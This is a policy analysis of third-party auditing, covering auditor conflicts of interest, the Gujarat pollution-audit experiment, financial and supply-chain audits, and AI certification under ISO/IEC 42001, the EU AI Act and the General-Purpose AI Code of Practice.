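After adoption, the DSA took almost six years less to produce its first audit reports than the GDPR took to produce its first European seal. The EU's cybersecurity scheme and the American defence scheme also took more than twice as long as the DSA. Only the medical-device rules were about as quick, and they started with experienced notified bodies. The DSA also covered all 19 designated services at once.

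An accredited scheme involves a wait, but it gives readers a common set of criteria, so a buyer can look up what a certified company had to meet. Readers of a DSA report have to work out which duties the auditor judged and whose definitions it used. The reports are also becoming harder to compare from year to year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that several companies had changed how they scored their risks, and that Meta had merged the risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram.

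### Do early audits improve?

Supporters of requiring audits before auditors are accredited can argue that auditors learn by auditing. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the DSA and a similar British law as the foundations of an algorithmic auditing industry. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits conducted under New York's Local Law 144, identified good practices and built software around them. They also recorded problems with data and metrics that future lawmakers could fix. Both work for Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, so they have an interest in a growing market, but their study was possible only because audits had already been conducted.

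The DSA reports also showed regulators that Facebook defines "without undue delay" in handling complaints as 72 hours, and "frequently" breaking the rules as doing so at least seven times in a year. A regulator that thinks these limits are too lax now knows what to change. Most auditors also added a table of conclusions for each duty in the second round, which makes their reports easier to use.

Holznagel worries that the weak first audits will become the standard for later ones, and Albert worries that auditors will settle into checking paperwork. Auditors' practice of withholding conclusions supports both concerns. In the third round, which had not been fully published by 1 December 2026, many auditors again declined to judge matters under investigation. KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors on these grounds, and Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the retailer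 Shein. The civil-liberties group Liberties found no meaningful change between the first two rounds in how platforms assessed threats to elections. That finding is about the platforms' own assessments, but better auditing should have pushed platforms to improve them.

So far the evidence supports the pessimists on the most important points. Auditors improved their presentation, which was easy, but changed much less where a firmer judgement might lead to a dispute with a client or the Commission. More practice is unlikely to remove that risk, so someone with authority has to say what the law requires. The Commission did this in July 2025 with guidelines on the protection of minors, and by 2026 most companies were comparing their own measures with those guidelines.

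Weaker audit methods have not entirely replaced stronger ones, though. FTI lost X as a client, but by the third round it was auditing AliExpress, which KPMG had audited in the first round. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace "very low". FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

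## Who pays the auditor, and whether audits find the truth

After FTI gave X a bad report under the DSA, X hired another auditor. Most audited companies likewise choose and pay their auditor and can replace it, while the regulators, customers and investors who rely on the report can do none of these things.

### How the conflict works

Suppose a factory must file an environmental audit every year and can choose its own auditor. Its manager hears which firms are strict and hires a lenient one. The lenient firm can also charge less, because it can take fewer measurements when both sides already know the result. Strict firms lose clients until they relax or leave the market. Readers would have to repeat the measurements to tell an honest report from a lenient one, so they have no easy way to reward honesty.

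As a rough rule, an auditor that cares only about money will report a fault when

p × L > F

Here p is the chance that someone discovers a false report, L is what the auditor then loses, and F is the future income it gives up by being honest. If nobody rechecks reports, p is close to zero and even a severe penalty hardly matters.

For AI evaluators, F includes access as well as fees. An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to test unreleased models. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, on what evaluators have told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

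### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Most choose the private firm that visits three times a year to measure their air and water pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

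The old rules already contained several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator and had to renew it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

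The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
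- Engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges' readings.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the two readings for each pollutant, in standard deviations so that different pollutants were comparable, and averaged the gaps:

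score = (average gap for water + average gap for air) ÷ 2

A score of 0 meant the readings matched on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had understated the pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, where auditors did not expect their readings to be checked. Auditors in that system had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% above it.

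| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% of readings | about 5% of readings |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still placed suspiciously many readings in that range. It did not increase the share of plants that filed an audit, and roughly 30% of plants in each group filed none in a given year.

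Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from selecting more honest firms. This is a problem for accreditation, which mostly examines the firm, because a competent firm may still report differently to a client that can replace it.

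The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator reserved harsh penalties for the worst violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response.

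The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few plants in the ordinary system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction.

Every plant in the reformed group received all four changes, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, pooled fees, repeat checks and bonuses. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still falsify the report. Without random assignment, plants would keep seeking lenient auditors, and without an adequate fee, nobody would pay for the measurements.

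Two findings suggest how individual parts of the reform worked, but both are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the parts separately. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began. In the ordinary system, auditors became more accurate after colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that the effect could fade over time, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with the auditors.

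Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state in 2015, and software now assigns the auditors. It left out the repeat measurements, the part that most directly raises the chance of catching a false report. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to recheck the plants. The experiment therefore never tested the combination Gujarat adopted. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held consultations on the model but changed nothing.

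### What auditors find in supply chains

Large brands often pay for audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories, but sometimes the supplier pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, all carried out by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid, and when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before. Teams with less experience or training also recorded fewer, as did all-male teams.

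This study was observational, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply have better factories, and a returning auditor may find less because the supplier fixed the earlier problems. No second team repeated the audits to show which count was right. Still, the result on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat, which was based on repeat measurements. The results on training and team membership suggest that some violations go unrecorded for reasons other than money.

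Even a careful auditor paid by the buyer can be deceived, because changing who pays does not stop a manager from unlocking doors only for the inspection. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports that workers at most of the sites in its recent investigations of clothing suppliers described how employers or recruiters covered up possible violations. Short and colleagues recall a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected labour standard, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

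### Inspections of financial auditors

American listed companies still hire their own auditors, but an outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work. Congress created the board in 2002. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates firms and can fine them. Each year its inspectors examine a selection of audits and count those in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion.

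*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The PCAOB has published figures for all inspected firms, and *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) covers audits of brokerages.

| Share of inspected audits with deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
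|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |
| Audits of brokerages | – | over 75% | 66% |

These figures would be good evidence that inspection works if the inspectors had been equally strict each year. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, a drop too large to put down to chance. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that progress accelerated as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, notes that the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut over the past year, under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration.

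The rate would fall if audits improved, but also if inspections became more lenient. Inspectors still found faults in the same round at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, which had rates of 34% and 33%. This is evidence against a general collapse in standards, but not against more lenient treatment of the largest firms. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, adds that the inspected audits are not necessarily representative or comparable from year to year.

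The public also sees only part of what the inspectors find. The law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. A deficient audit also does not necessarily mean that the accounts are false, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte, where it found three of 64 audits deficient.

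### When approved assessors failed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

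A German woman with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP used the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Germany had designated TÜV Rheinland as competent, but PIP could still prepare for its routine audits. The MDR now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years.

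The credit-rating agencies failed for a different reason. Before 2008, banks bundled loans into investments and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. In an opinion article, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought an investment did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but this did not stop banks from shopping for ratings.

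Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that competence was not the main problem. One found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan packages more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The other compared an agency paid by the issuers of debt with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

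A 2026 dispute concerns audits that may have involved little actual checking. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous post accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance services, of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve denies the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, its founders blamed a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign using stolen and misrepresented data. They also admitted that the company had grown too fast, and offered customers free new audits and a new network of auditors. The startup investor Y Combinator has cut ties with Delve, and several customers have said they are moving to rival services.

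### What each remedy costs

When a public body assigns the auditor, F falls because the company can no longer dismiss a strict one. Assignment by software costs little to run, and in Gujarat neither officials nor auditors can influence the result. The larger drawback is that a new auditor lacks the previous one's knowledge of the company. Where a company is complicated and takes time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

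Pooled fees also lower F, but only if the company doesn't choose the auditor. In Gujarat, the pool paid auditors nearly twice the ordinary price because the fee had to cover measurements they had previously skipped. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants AI companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Evaluators would still fear losing access under such a fund. New York's attorney general secured a smaller change in 2008, when the rating agencies agreed to require payment up front, so an agency would keep its fee even if the bank disliked the rating.

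Rotation is easy to require, but the evidence for it is weak. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports. In the supply-chain audits, returning auditors recorded fewer violations, which supports sending different people. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, argued for compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out of its 2002 reform. If the company picks the next auditor, rotation may give it regular opportunities to find a more lenient one.

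Repeat checks raise p, and the other penalties depend on them. Their cost in Gujarat was part of the estimated $1,300 per plant. But they need something a second person can measure. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of an AI model, but it cannot measure whether the company was right to judge a risk acceptable. Bonuses for accuracy have the same limitation. Letting several teams work independently is a partial substitute. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators recommended this in a 2026 letter, which asked companies to give each group the access their own safety employees have. Readers could then compare the teams' judgements, but the company would have to support several audits and share its secrets more widely.

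Legal liability raises L, but often too late and by too little. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. French courts were still ruling on TÜV Rheinland's liability in the PIP case in 2021, eleven years after inspectors exposed the fraud. Larger penalties could make auditors less informative, however. Albert suspected that fear of liability was one reason accountancy firms declined to judge platforms under investigation by the European Commission.

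Losing a licence should deter an auditor more than a fine would, but regulators may hesitate to revoke one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, the energy company it audited. Since then, according to Scholl, governments have avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few would remain. A new field with three or four approved AI auditors would have the same problem from the start, because withdrawing one licence would lengthen the wait for audits.

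### A market in AI verifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar system of independent verification organizations (IVOs). As Scholl describes it, the government sets the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licenses IVOs to check them. Developers that choose to be certified by an IVO get partial protection from liability. An IVO can lose its licence if the systems it certifies do not achieve the outcomes.

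Supporters want verifiers to compete so that they keep inventing better ways to measure safety, which a government agency might do slowly. It took more than eight years after the GDPR's adoption for a company to receive the first European seal, which gives that argument some force. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argues that independent verifiers could separate technical findings from political decisions. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer it supervises. Scholl objects that verifiers in Fathom's version lack this power, so they could punish a client only by giving up their own revenue.

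Scholl's main objection is that developers will choose the fastest and cheapest verifier. An IVO that does more than the government's minimum takes longer, charges more and loses clients. In some markets, buyers resist this. Someone buying an office building, for example, has reason to insist on a strict inspection because they do not want it to burn down. Scholl thinks some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, partly because other people would bear much of the harm if it went wrong. Assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from shopping around, but he argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

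Most of the evidence on competition supports him. In Gujarat, auditors competed on price until an ordinary audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. Short and colleagues also cite research finding that auditors are more lenient when they face more competition. But Duflo and colleagues mention signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's ordinary market. That premium was evidently too small to keep most reports honest.

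However, Scholl draws too sharp a choice between competition and random assignment. Gujarat's reform stopped auditors from competing for clients but let them compete for bonuses, and the most accurate half earned 50% more than the least accurate quarter. A licensing authority could assign AI developers to IVOs at random but give more work to the IVOs whose findings held up when another team repeated the tests, so that IVOs would still have a reason to improve their methods.

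This would require an authority with the staff and access to repeat the tests. Supporters of private verification hoped governments could do without much of that expertise. The alternative is to judge IVOs by whether the systems they certify cause harm. If the harms are rare disasters, IVOs could issue careless certificates for years before anyone noticed. Scholl estimates that the rating agencies could expect to go about a decade before facing any penalties.

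## AI certificates and the EU AI Act

Companies can already get an accredited AI certificate, and several frontier AI companies hold one. It covers how a company manages its AI work and does not involve testing the models. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates AI products directly, but it lets most makers declare their own compliance. It does not require a certificate for the general-purpose models that frontier companies build.

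### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to set its goals for AI and decide which risks to accept. The company first defines which of its activities the system covers. It then assesses its AI's risks and effects on people and society, chooses measures to address them, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 possible measures, called controls, on subjects such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, and a company may leave one out if it justifies the omission in writing.

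IEC (2025) classifies certification against the standard as third-party conformity assessment. The auditor first reads the company's documents to judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In the second stage, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

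A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025 and sets out how certifiers should do this work. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Its table of contents lists conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, access to the client's documents, suspension and withdrawal of certificates, and a binding annex on audit time (ISO, 2025). The annex could matter a good deal because certifiers who compete on price are tempted to spend fewer days on each client.

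### Eleven months to an accredited certificate

ANAB, the American accreditor, opened a programme for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in January 2024, and ANSI later counted 15 bodies that had applied for or gained accreditation. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2 October 2024) reported that Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first to gain it. Schellman then certified Evisort, a legal software company. A press release from Evisort's supplier TrustCloud places Evisort among the first companies in the world to receive an accredited certificate. AWS announced its own accredited certificate the month after Schellman's accreditation. The first accredited certificates came no more than about eleven months after the standard was published.

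Some companies were certified before their certifier was accredited. A-LIGN, another American firm, certified the AI video company Synthesia in September and gained ANAB accreditation only afterwards. It then told existing customers that their certificates counted as accredited.

Other accreditors followed. The Dutch accreditor, RvA, accredited the certifier BSI in December 2024, which BSI (2024) announced on the 9th. The British accreditor, UKAS, ran a pilot first, and at one point listed seven certifiers as close to finishing and twelve more as in progress. BSI was the first that UKAS accredited, in November 2025, and BSI (2026) announced in March that ANAB had also accredited it.

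Eleven months is fast compared with the eight years that the GDPR's European seal took. This is partly because the eleven months are counted from when the standard was finished, which leaves out the years of drafting. Certifiers could also adapt the methods they already used for information security, and accreditors did not wait for ISO/IEC 42006, which came out nine months after Schellman's accreditation. But the standard also leaves most decisions about what a company must do with AI to the company itself, so it avoids the question that held up the GDPR schemes.

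The speed has also attracted sellers without accreditation. The press release *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells accredited certification, but buyers can easily act on it by asking which body accredited a certificate's issuer.

### Which frontier companies hold one

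| Company | What the certificate covers | Certifier and date, where the company gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; listed among the credentials for its commercial products | Schellman, accredited by ANAB; announced January 2025 |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as "AI producer and AI provider" | – |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Accredited certificate for Google Cloud announced December 2024 |
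| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | – |
| Amazon (AWS) | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Accredited certificate announced November 2024 |

The scopes in the table differ a lot. Amazon's covers four named services, so a customer learns nothing from it about Amazon's other services. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* claims the widest scope and displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified", but does not name the certifier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists the products each audit covers, has columns for two security and privacy standards and a security audit, but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

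Readers can look up some of the certificates. Google points to an international database of accredited certificates, and Microsoft offers its certificate and audit report for Microsoft 365 through an online portal. However, public registers do not always state a certificate's scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an ISO/IEC 42001 entry without one.

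### A certified company can release a dangerous model

Suppose a company's procedures require it to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and require a committee to approve each release. An auditor picks two recent models, and the company passes the audit because it produces a test report and signed minutes for each. In the tests, the first model refused every dangerous request, while the second gave expert advice on growing a pathogen. The committee released the second model anyway because it trusted a filter to block such answers.

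Both releases followed the procedure. The auditor could object if the committee had ignored a limit in the company's rules, but the company sets that limit. Testing whether the filter works requires trying to get past it, and the standard does not require the auditor to do so. A company with a poor filter could therefore hold the same certificate as one with a good filter.

The certificate can also be older than the model. Anthropic (2025) announced its certification on 13 January. That May, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The January certificate could not have reflected this large change in the possible danger.

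Anthropic says the certificate independently validates its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, which is a fair description of a management-system audit. Anthropic also hopes the certificate will reassure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety", which is harder to audit. Certifiers are more cautious in their own documents. EY CertifyPoint certified Google's quality management under a different ISO standard, and warns on the certificate that it gives no assurance about Google's performance, because the assessment relied on samples.

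A certificate still has some value. A company that has never written down who may approve a release would fail the audit, and the auditor's yearly visits make it harder for a certified company to let its procedures lapse.

### Two routes for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Most are listed in its Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, grading exams and policing, with exceptions for minor tasks. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts, for which EU product law already requires third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

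Under the internal-control route in Annex VI, the provider (usually the company that developed the AI system) checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the AI system's technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirms that the design process and planned monitoring match that documentation. Finally, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider takes part, so this report calls the route self-declaration. Products such as kettles follow the same basic arrangement.

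Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the provider's quality-management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the data used for training and testing. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it can run its own. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, but only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. The resulting certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

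| AI system | Route | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (such as face recognition or emotion recognition), if the provider fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Optional |
| Biometrics, if no such standards exist or the provider applied them only in part | Annex VII | Required |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure | Annex VI | None |
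| Safety components of products under EU product law | The procedure in that product law, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

Outside assessment before sale is the exception under the EU AI Act. A company selling software that ranks job applicants in the EU can comply without third-party certification, while an employer using similar software in New York City needs an independent bias audit every year. The EU's requirements are much broader than the single ratio required in New York, but the provider judges whether it has met them. EU authorities that doubt a provider's declaration have stronger powers than the US officials who enforced Safe Harbor. They can demand the documentation and training data, and in some circumstances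 the source code. It is unclear whether they will have enough staff to use these powers. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to other Annex III uses without a new law.

### Standards that decide who needs an assessor

Many of the Act's requirements are too vague to test. Article 15, for instance, calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which no laboratory can measure until someone specifies a threshold or a test method. The Act leaves these details to harmonised standards. A system that meets those standards is presumed to conform to the requirements they cover, as is the case for other products under EU law.

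The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before that, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC must draft the text, consult the public and hold a vote. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, report that the committee missed its original 2025 deadline and would continue work into 2026. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot substitute for a cited standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and the Act's requirements mostly concern a particular system. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a separate standard for the quality-management system that the Act requires.

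A late standard leaves providers of biometric systems unsure of what to do. It also means they must use a notified body instead of internal control, unless the Commission issues common specifications as a substitute for the standard. Demand for assessors would then be greatest when the field is newest and assessors are scarcest. These assessors would also have to judge systems without agreed criteria. The first auditors under the Digital Services Act were in roughly the same position, so they relied on platforms' own definitions.

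Before a notified body can start work, a member state must name a notifying authority to designate it. That authority examines the applicant's independence, staff, security and insurance, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. The deadline for naming the national authorities was 2 August 2025, and many member states missed it. Bodies already designated under product law can check AI in those products if they also meet some of the AI Act's rules on independence and expertise. This could save time, but some of these bodies also certify medical devices and already have a long queue.

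The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 and AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

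The new dates are about three and a half and four years after the Act's adoption. The medical-device rules, which had experienced notified bodies, produced their first certificate in under three years, while the cybersecurity scheme took six. Like the medical-device rules, the AI Act already sets out its requirements and its rules for assessors. But it lacks detailed criteria, and it needs assessors with skills that few notified bodies have had to use. Most providers of Annex III systems can at least declare compliance by the deadline without waiting for an assessor.

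### Two attempts to certify an emotion detector

A research team in Graz, Austria, carried out a trial AI assessment using the AI Assessment Catalogue, a long questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor decides how serious the risk is in each area, sets objectives and criteria, and collects evidence that the system meets them.

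Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) chose the software behind RIOT, a 2018 art installation, for the first trial in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*. A visitor watches a film of a riot while a webcam records her face. A small neural network called EmoPy classifies her expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes in response. The software was open source and unusually well documented, so it should have been an easy case.

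Even so, the assessors had to assume that RIOT used a standard version of its model, because its makers had not disclosed which trained model the installation used or which emotions it had learned to detect. The developers had moved on to other work, although the lead developer answered some questions. The assessors rated four of the six subjects as medium risk and had time to assess two of them. They concluded that the system could pass on reliability with better testing and documentation, but that it could not pass on fairness without major changes, because nobody had defined which groups to compare or measured how well the model worked for them.

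They also found the catalogue slow to use, with some nearly duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer. The catalogue asks for documents and never directly for code. This would suit a company that wants to protect its secrets, but an assessor who reads only documents depends on what the company chose to measure.

The second trial showed how much this can hide. The researchers rebuilt the model so that they could test and change it. Its accuracy was about 54%, more than double what random guessing would achieve with four emotions. But when they looked at the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, its average confidence was only about 27%. They also measured the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

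H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to emotion i. With four emotions, the entropy is highest when each gets 25%:

H = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

The rebuilt model scored 1.38, which means it spread its probabilities almost evenly even when it picked the right answer, and the published accuracy figures didn't show this.

The researchers then enlarged the network, added images, and labelled them by apparent gender, race and age. The improved version reached 68.19% accuracy, above their minimum of 60%. Confidence rose to 78.7% and entropy fell to 0.53. They concluded that the system now met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

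That conclusion deserves some caution because the team assessed its own work. The model was right for only 45.61% of faces aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues disclosed and accepted this, saying that elderly people were not RIOT's main audience and that more training images were unavailable. They also accepted a gap of 7.85 percentage points between the best- and worst-served racial groups. An outside assessor might have agreed, but no harmonised standard yet defines how large a gap is too large.

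The confidence figures are also less reassuring than they look. If both averages cover all the model's answers, the improved version is about ten points more confident than it is accurate, so it now overrates its answers instead of underrating them. Overconfidence can be the worse fault in a system that people rely on. It is unclear how closely the rebuilt model resembled the one in the first trial. The team reported 15,640 trainable parameters for the original and about 1,700 for the rebuilt model, so the original may not have had the same low confidence.

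The labels and extra tests exposed real weaknesses, and the team says it looked for them because of the catalogue. But the exercise did not prove compliance with the Act, as the researchers stress. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not one of the Act's procedures. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics under Annex III. If someone put this system on the market as a high-risk product before the relevant standards or common specifications existed, the Act would require a notified body to assess it, rather than allow a self-assessment.

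### General-purpose models need no certificate

A frontier company's main product usually falls outside both routes. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that other companies build with them, and its rules for these models do not involve notified bodies. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which covers the largest models.

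Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

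The safety chapter comes closest to requiring an outside audit. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, and must give them adequate access, information and time. It can go without them in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase the risk.
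- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

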